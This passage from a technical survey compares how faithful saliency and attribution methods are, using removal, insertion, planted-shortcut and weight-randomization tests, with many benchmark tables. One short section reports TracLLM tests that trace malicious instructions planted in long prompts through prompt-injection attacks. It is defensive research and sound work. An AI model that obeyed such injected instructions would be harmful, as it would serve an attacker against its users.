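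Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own saliency method, RISE. RISE multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability among the masks that keep it. It makes each mask by switching the few dozen cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, then enlarging the grid with soft edges, so the map looks smooth despite the coarse grid. In a photograph of several sheep, the map for a mistaken prediction of "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

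### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two similar measures for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. If p is the probability of the class the model predicted and r is the set of highest-scoring words, then

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(r alone)

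High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and the map highlights only "superb". If the probability is 0.94 without that word and 0.93 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.02, because the word is enough for the prediction but not necessary.

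DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cutoff. The table lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for the five datasets on which they used BERT with an LSTM on top.

| Dataset (average tokens) | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (774) | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
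| FEVER, fact checking (327) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (303) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E, common sense (28) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI, inference (16) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures in every row. Attention weights sometimes did no better than random scores, although they agreed best with the passages people had marked on three of the five datasets. On CoS-E, removing LIME's top words had by far the largest effect. Its scores agreed with people's markings slightly less than random scores did, so judging the maps by how sensible they look would have favoured the wrong method.

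LIME has an advantage here, though, because it computes its scores by deleting words, as the test does. Its negative sufficiency on MultiRC means that the model was more confident with LIME's top words alone than with the whole text. LIME's scores have signs, so its top words are those that favour the predicted class, and keeping only these removes any evidence against that class. A map can therefore get a better (lower) sufficiency score by leaving out opposing evidence.

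Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient methods performed best overall on a broader set of measures that included removal. Their removal test also differed in that they masked from 0 to 100% of the words, in steps of ten percentage points, and measured the loss of task accuracy rather than the change in one class's probability.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to all these tests is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels grey. The score may fall because of the grey pixels rather than the missing evidence. It may also stay high when it should fall. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models stayed confident after losing most of their input tokens, even when the remaining text looked like nonsense to a person.

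*AttributionLab* (2023) gives direct evidence that this matters, using networks whose correct attributions were known in advance. When the replacement pixels had values that were absent from the training data, the insertion and deletion tests' rankings of saliency methods agreed substantially less with the ranking based on the correct attributions.

One response is to choose the filling carefully. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that restoring an oval patch to a plain grey canvas may produce a confident prediction of "balloon". They therefore start insertion from a blurred photograph, which leaves no sharp outlines around the restored parts. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. The two scores use different fillings, so the relation between insertion and deletion in the goldfinch example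 no longer holds exactly.

Another reply is to retrain the model. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the best-known version, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which retrains the model each time it removes the top features. The new model has been trained on incomplete inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that the test then evaluates a different model from the one the map explains. For example, if researchers erase the small corner marker that the classifier relied on in each image and then retrain, the new network may learn to recognize the objects themselves and do just as well. The test would then count the marker as unimportant, although the original network depended on it.

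Another method takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and combines the two curves. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, using the same filling for both, and call the result symmetric relevance gain. If grey patches lower the probability by 0.1 on average along both curves, the 0.1 cancels. They cite evidence that the separate scores rank methods inconsistently when the filling changes and that the difference is more reliable. However, subtraction cannot cancel an effect that depends on the shape of the removed area, which differs greatly between pixel maps and region maps.

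### Scattered pixels and solid regions

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, so its early steps stay close to the input that the map explains. Insertion starts from a black image, which is unlike a real photograph. The paper also shows that spread-out maps do better on insertion, since they restore useful context along with the main evidence, while sharper maps do better on deletion.

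*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives scores for both pixel-based and region-based methods on small images of handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion, digits | Deletion, digits | Insertion, photographs | Deletion, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.973 | 0.126 | 0.27 | 0.029 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.120 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
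| LIME | 0.807 | 0.388 | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| XRAI | 0.956 | 0.151 | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.120 | 0.50 | 0.044 |

On photographs, XRAI scores better than integrated gradients on insertion but worse on deletion, although both start from the same kind of pixel score. A likely reason is the pattern of the removed pixels. Removing 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph means blackening about 2,500 pixels. Scattering them evenly puts a black dot in every patch of 4 by 5 pixels and disturbs the texture of the whole picture, while removing them as a single block leaves the other 95% intact. The scattered version may disrupt a network's prediction more even if its pixels are no more informative than the rest, so a low deletion score is a weak reason to prefer pixel maps.

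When the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score, XRAI leads on photographs, with 0.31 against 0.24 for integrated gradients. Neither ranking necessarily holds for a particular photograph, because the scores vary widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.25 for insertion. On the digits, LIME was clearly the worst of the five methods on both tests, which suggests that superpixels are a poor unit for thin strokes in a tiny image.

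### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced a form of insertion along with XRAI and named the results performance information curves. For each photograph and saliency map, the test works as follows:

1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Sharpen the highest-scoring part, leaving the rest blurred, like a portrait with an out-of-focus background.
3. Save the result in the WebP image format and divide its file size by that of the original photograph.
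4. Run the classifier on the result.
5. Repeat with larger and larger parts, then combine the results from many photographs into a curve.

The horizontal axis is the relative file size, a proxy for the amount of information in the picture. The vertical axis is either the classifier's accuracy or the softmax probability of the original class divided by its value for the sharp photograph. The table shows the area under each curve on ImageNet photographs, where higher is better.

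| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
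| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random scores | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score almost the same. On the softmax measure, Grad-CAM leads by 0.011 on ResNet-50 and XRAI leads by 0.017 on Inception. Their accuracy scores differ by 0.003 or less. Both methods score far higher than every pixel method.

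Using file size as the horizontal axis contributes to that lead. Kapishnikov and colleagues considered using the sharpened area but rejected it because it "heavily penalizes" methods that produce connected regions. A thousand sharp pixels scattered over an object can suggest its whole shape, while a thousand in one patch may show only some fur. File size penalizes scattered pixels instead, because they break up the smooth blurred background everywhere and take far more bytes to store in WebP than a single sharp patch.

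They give two reasons for the choice. The first is that edges carry more information per pixel than smooth areas, which is a fair point about information. The second is that people find cluttered pictures harder to take in, which concerns readability and has no bearing on whether a map is faithful.

XRAI pools the pixel scores from integrated gradients with black and white baselines, so comparing the first and third rows shows the effect of using regions. Pooling raises the ResNet-50 softmax score from 0.575 to 0.749. Some of this gain may come from averaging away noise, and some from how solid regions compress. The comparison has no control to separate the two. Running XRAI on random pixel scores would help, because any gain over scattered random pixels would come from the regions alone.

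Another reason for caution is that the edge detector, which doesn't use the model, beat the plain gradient on ResNet-50 when scored by accuracy. Sharpening the edges of a blurred photograph helps a classifier recognize the object whether or not the map reflects the original prediction.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also measured localization, which is how well each map matches the outline of the labelled object. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is much larger on this measure.

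| Method | Area under the curve | F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |

These scores assume that the model relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognizes the car partly by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower. Kapishnikov and colleagues similarly say that, for a husky in the snow, it is valuable to discover that the snow also matters. XRAI also has an advantage on this test because its segments already follow visible edges.

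*XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions* takes the similar rankings on its curves and on localization as a sign that the curves can replace localization when no object outlines are available. But if a classifier relies on backgrounds, a faithful map should do well on the curves and badly on localization, so agreement between the two tests is not necessarily a good sign.

### Fixing how much of a prompt remains

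For models that generate text, the amount of input a test keeps can distort the results as much as the input's shape does. Huang and Chan found this problem in two 2024 measures meant to make removal gentler. These measures treat each token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token, instead of deleting the top words outright. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in about 80% of the random draws and becomes a zero vector in the rest.

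The measures then compare the model's predictions for the next token, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let D₀ be the distance between the original prediction and the prediction when every token is zero. The two scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D(keeping high-scoring tokens)) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(removing high-scoring tokens) / D₀

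Higher values are better for both. The expected number of tokens kept equals the sum of the scores, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text. The prediction then barely changes, and the method's sufficiency is misleadingly high.

Huang and Chan correct this by choosing a target share π and raising every score to a power α so that the average score equals π. For example, one map might give four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another might give them 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The first keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. With π = 0.45, the second map stays as it is. The first needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and these also add up to 1.8. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging 15 random draws each time, and report the area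 under the curve.

The correction overturns the ranking. The table shows sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, with each method's rank among these eight in brackets. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so only the ranks can be compared.

| Method | Words kept, original measure | Original score | Score with π fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
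| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.568 (7) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.574 (5) |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

On the new measure, random scores fall from second place to last, as they should. Value zeroing and attention weights move to the top; they came last on the old measure mainly because they kept so few words. This casts doubt on any earlier comparison that used the original measures without checking how many words each method kept.

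Comprehensiveness is less reassuring even after the correction. On the short reviews in SST2, random scores beat every attribution method for Mistral-7B. Averaged over all five datasets, they also beat integrated gradients for the larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.377 to 0.366). Huang and Chan report that attribution methods do better than random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They cannot tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, highlights are usually meant to pick out a few words, and the methods show no advantage over chance at that end of the scale.

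Zeroed embeddings are also unfamiliar inputs. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, comprehensiveness for the 8-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. A score above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the prediction more than removing all of them. Random scores reached 1.89, more than attention weights or value zeroing, so much of this effect comes from damage to the prompt rather than the loss of particular evidence.

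Huang and Chan also ran the ordinary tests, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time in rank order and counting how often the predicted label changed. Random scores had the worst average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on both tests. Grad-ELLM had the best average on corrected comprehensiveness but came only seventh of nine on insertion. The researchers attribute the low ranking to its dense maps, in which a little noise can swap the order of neighbouring words. Such swaps worsen the result of a test that uses only the order but barely affect one that uses the scores themselves. The zero-vector test used for the Jacobian Scopes also depends on rank order, so its results do not carry over to the corrected measures.

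### Superpixels on scanned documents

The comparisons so far changed the method or the test but kept the unit of scoring fixed. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) kept LIME's procedure the same and changed only the segmentation. Their classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which have similar layouts and which the network often confused.

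Besides Quickshift and SLIC, the experiments used regions designed for documents. Some versions used the boxes that text-recognition software drew around each piece of text, and others divided the page into a regular grid. Some combined the two, keeping each text box whole and dividing only the space around it. LIME replaced the removed regions with black.

The stability measure is the rank correlation between LIME's scores from repeated runs on the same page, each using different random copies. The table also gives the R-squared of LIME's linear surrogate.

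| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R-squared | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
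| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone scored better than both superpixel algorithms on every measure. With Quickshift, the insertion and deletion scores were almost equal, so the ranking of the regions was hardly better than random.

Telnoff and colleagues say document-based units are stable both because they are meaningful and because there are fewer of them. The results in the table mainly support the second reason. The most stable segmentation was a plain grid of 16 rectangles, drawn without regard to the page's content. Dividing the background more finely lowered the agreement at every step, from 0.843 to 0.615, although the text boxes stayed the same. This is consistent with LIME needing more copies as the number of regions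 grows.

Stable explanations can also come from a surrogate that fits poorly. Runs with SLIC agreed far better than runs with Quickshift, but the surrogate explained only 22% of the variation with SLIC, compared with 39% with Quickshift. The Quickshift figure may overstate the fit if Quickshift used more regions, because a surrogate with more coefficients fits its own sample more closely. R-squared also rises slightly over the three finest grids, even as agreement falls.

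The strangest result is in the row that adds one background region to the text boxes, where insertion drops from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rises from 0.031 to 0.359. This is probably because LIME never hides the page around the text when it uses text boxes alone. Insertion would then start from a white page with black rectangles on it. With a background region, it starts from an entirely black page, and the classifier may recognize nothing until the background is restored. If so, some of the advantage of text boxes over superpixels comes from covering less of the page, and the insertion scores are not a fair comparison of the segmentations.

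Many documents in the RVL-CDIP dataset carry an identification code that is typical of their category, and classifiers use it as a shortcut. According to earlier work that Telnoff and colleagues cite, this affects between 25% and 50% of predictions, and accuracy drops substantially when researchers cover the codes. In that work, standard LIME explanations did not reveal the problem.

Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. LIME with SLIC ranked the code in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and its lowest was 71st. Someone reading the SLIC maps would almost certainly have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents.

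They blame the coarseness of superpixels, which merge a small code with the blank paper around it. But a segmentation with at least 71 regions is not coarse overall, and in one of their examples SLIC divided the code among several superpixels. Dividing a shortcut can also hide it. Under the limit derived earlier for image LIME, if the classifier needs the whole code and the code spans three superpixels, each superpixel gets only a quarter of the credit.

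The count includes only documents where text boxes ranked the code first, so it doesn't show how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed. The researchers also didn't cover the code in those 15 documents to confirm that the predictions changed. Still, text boxes ranked the code first in 25% of documents, which is at the lower end of the earlier estimate, and the earlier experiments did cover the codes.

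### Regions, sampling and formula

A method such as LIME or RISE combines a way to divide the image, a way to choose which regions to hide in each copy, and a formula that turns the model's outputs into scores. Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of these parts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which required nearly a billion runs of the models.

They compared a 7 by 7 grid with 49 SLIC superpixels, so both had about the same number of regions. They also tried smoothing the finished map. Each region's mask fades towards its edges, and a pixel's smoothed score is the average of nearby regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covers that pixel. The table shows symmetric relevance gain in percentage points, averaged over the other choices. SHAP here means the version that fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights.

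| Regions and scores | LIME's formula | SHAP's formula | RISE's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Scores rise by 3.0 to 3.7 points down each column, while the formulas in any one row differ by at most 1.2. The earlier comparison of LIME variants fits this pattern, since new regions changed the results more than new formulas did. The survey benchmark's insertion scores, 0.50 for RISE and 0.34 for LIME, reflect each method's regions as well as its formula, so the difference may have little to do with RISE's formula.

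The choice of copies mattered even more. With 4,000 or 8,000 copies, hiding each region with a probability of one half gave SHAP's formula 24.0 points. SHAP's usual scheme, which starts with copies that hide almost nothing or almost everything, gave it 18.8.

The formula does matter when there are few copies. With 50 random copies, LIME's formula scored 6.8 and RISE's scored 16.0. LIME's formula had to estimate 49 coefficients and a constant from those 50 results, which left no extra results to average out the interactions between regions. With 400 copies, LIME's formula scored 24.1 and RISE's scored 22.9.

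Smoothing improved every combination in the table. The gain may partly reflect the test rather than an advantage of finer scores over coarse ones, since smoothing only blends the scores of neighbouring regions and adds no new information about the model. When all the pixels in a region have the same score, the test removes them in an arbitrary order. Smoothing breaks these ties, so the test usually removes the centre of an important region before its edges.

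SLIC scored better than the grid on these photographs, but on the scanned documents the 4 by 4 grid scored better on everything except deletion. The grid had fewer regions in the second case, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that following colour boundaries helps when colour separates the objects but is of little use on a page of black text. Pihlgren and Främling add that a map that scores well on their test may not be useful to people, who probably read a map of large regions differently from one of edges and textures.

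### Stable maps that disagree

Even if repeated runs of LIME on one network agree, a similar network might produce a different map. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity*, using networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated image looks to people. They took six image networks with fixed weights and trained a small predictor on top of each ten times, with different random seeds and training images.

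The LIME maps used SLIC with up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 copies per image, keeping each superpixel with a probability of 0.7. The surrogate's R-squared averaged between about 0.43 and 0.60, depending on the network, so it left about 40% or more of the variation unexplained. Even so, maps from the ten versions of one network had an average correlation of about 0.85. The overlap between their top 5% of pixels was lower, from 0.39 to 0.52, so the part a reader would notice first varied more than the map as a whole.

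The correlations between different networks were low for LIME and close to zero for a method that masks small squares around every pixel, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. LIME used superpixels computed from the image alone, so differences in segmentation cannot explain the disagreement.

The high agreement within each network is less impressive than it sounds, because only the small predictor on top changed between versions. The disagreement between networks may not be a fault in the maps, since networks that use different cues should have different maps. Two of the six networks, both of the VGG type, predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the other four also picked up something specific to authenticity. Because the networks disagree, no single map can be read as an account of the cues that people use.

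Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged all 60 predictors into one ensemble, which predicted the ratings better than any single network. Explaining the ensemble by masking small squares took several hours per image, so they tried LIME as a faster alternative. LIME's surrogate model fitted the ensemble fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6. They concluded that LIME could not replace direct masking in this case.

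## Tests in which the right answer is known

An experimenter can build a classifier, or its training data, so that the prediction has to depend on particular words or pixels. A map that misses them is then wrong. Removal tests are less clear because they cannot fully separate the loss of evidence from damage to the input. Comparing a map with people's highlights only shows whether it picks the words people would have used. Sarpong and Commey consider tests with known answers important because the passages that people mark as evidence cannot show what a model relies on. The drawback is that the classifier, or the pattern it has learned, is artificial.

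### Classifiers limited to ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test when they introduced LIME. They trained classifiers on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews. Two of the classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree, could use at most ten words for any one prediction. For each of 400 test reviews, they knew which words the classifier had used and counted how many were among the ten that LIME picked. LIME found more than 90% of them for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

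A greedy procedure that removed one influential word at a time did much worse on the decision tree, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output. LIME does better because it removes many words at once.

The test counts the relevant words that LIME found but does not penalise it for highlighting irrelevant ones. If a prediction used only four words, a list of ten could contain all four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Conditions also favoured LIME, since the classifiers took as input the same units that LIME switches off, and LIME made 15,000 copies of each review, three times its default.

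In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues planted ten artificial words in the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but at least 5 percentage points apart on the test data. A simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest that depended on them less. This user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy procedure, and submodular pick improved the results further. The simulation assumes that the user recognizes every artificial word, but a real user may not know that a highlighted word is a shortcut.

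### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in ordinary text, so their classifiers had to learn the real task as well. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted special tokens that occurred nowhere else in the data, and set the label by one of three rules:

- A single token determines the label.
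- A token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text (token in context).
- Two tokens determine the label by their order (ordered pair).

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also put one token alone into some of the original texts and left the label unchanged, so neither token was informative by itself. In their example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets a negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea", while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label.

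They then checked that the classifiers followed the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every classifier trained on the planted data was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Averaged over the three rules, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Each method received two scores, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, meaning first place for a single token or the first two places for a pair. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If "zeroa" ranks first and "onea" ranks 40th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 40.

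Each cell in the table gives precision for BERT on short reviews, long reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order. LIME used 3,000 copies, and integrated gradients used logits and 1,000 points.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
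| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| LIME, unknown token | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.67 / 0.70 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 0.58 |

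The L2 norm of a single gradient, one of the simplest methods, was clearly the best for pairs of tokens. Its mean rank for them was 2, the best possible, on all three datasets. LIME matched it on single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, make its gradients less noisy.

The results for the LSTM are very different:

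| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.20 / 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.79 / 0.95 |
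| Integrated gradients, unknown token | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| LIME, unknown token | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
| LIME, deletion | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.70 |
| Random scores | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.06 |

Gradient times input was perfect on single tokens but fell to 0.35 for a token in context in long reviews, so testing only single tokens would have been misleading. Integrated gradients with the zero vector did best on the LSTM, averaging 0.88 over its nine results. LIME with the unknown token came second on both models, averaging 0.85 on the LSTM and 0.83 on BERT. That makes it a reasonable choice for an untested architecture, although each result comes from a single training run.

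Precision and mean rank can favour different methods. The next table shows both for the LSTM, for a token in context in long reviews.

| Method | Precision | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, deletion | 0.73 | 76 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.67 | 118 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 212 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 161 |

LIME was the most likely to put both planted tokens at the top, but when it missed one, that token could rank very low. A reader willing to look at a few dozen words would do better with the L2 norm. Gradient times input ranked the last of the planted tokens lower than a random order would.

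LIME's performance also depended on its settings. For ordered pairs in long reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown token usually worked better than using the mask token. Bastings and colleagues point out that the unknown token appears when BERT is trained on the classification task, but the mask token does not. The best replacement may therefore depend on the later stages of a model's training.

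### One word at the top and the bottom

The choice of method matters just as much for ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues show four maps of the same film review for the same BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" has the highest score by the L2 norm, the lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and one in the middle by integrated gradients. In their later blog post, LIME's score is also in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with good or bad reviews could not tell from these maps whether this example supports the suspicion.

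Some of the disagreement may come only from signs. A word that counts strongly against the prediction can rank first by the unsigned L2 norm and last by a signed method, although both scores indicate that it matters. Ranking words by the absolute values of their signed scores would test this, though it would not explain the middling score from integrated gradients. The planted tokens suggest trusting the L2 norm for BERT, but the L2 norm cannot show whether "eastwood" made the review seem more positive or more negative.

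### Planted examples and instructions in prompts

A prompt can also contain a part that the model must use. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave language models a series of examples and asked them to continue the pattern. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", for instance, the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. A further example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An accurate map should give that example one of the two highest scores, since the model has to compare it with at least one other.

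Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all released before 2025, on prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. They fine-tuned the models on the tasks and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. Erasing one example at a time generally found the decisive example most often. They note that this is expected, because the question has no definite answer without that example. The gradient norm often beat integrated gradients, as it did for BERT, but gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt.

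For the gradient methods, Ye and colleagues scored each example by summing its token scores, which may have affected these results. Summing favours long examples when the scores are norms. In the task with repeated letters, the decisive example always differs in length from the rest, because adding two and doubling give the same answer only for inputs of two letters. Its total could therefore be higher or lower partly because of its length.

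*TracLLM* (2025) tests methods on long prompts in which an attacker has planted malicious texts. In prompt-injection attacks on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the method that LIME and ContextCite share had a precision of 0.72. A method based on Shapley values, which SHAP also uses, had a precision of 0.68, and the paper's own method had 0.94.

ContextCite did better in the tests described earlier, where it ranked a single injected instruction first more than 95% of the time. Some of the *TracLLM* tests use three or five injected instructions, and *TracLLM* notes that each one alone can produce the answer the attacker wants. As with repeated facts, the credit is divided among them, so no single sentence stands out. The right answer is also less certain in these tests, because the model may have followed only one of the injected instructions.

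### Networks that have learned nothing

For images, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used a weaker known answer. They knew that a network with random weights had learned nothing about its classes, although they did not know which pixels a trained network used. If a method produces the same map for both networks, the map cannot be evidence of what the trained one learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps after each stage. It also randomized one layer at a time. In a separate check, it shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the class of a new image, because the labels it learned have nothing to do with what the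 images show.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. So many scores changed sign that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values still correlated with those in the original map, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero, so for a white digit on a black background even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

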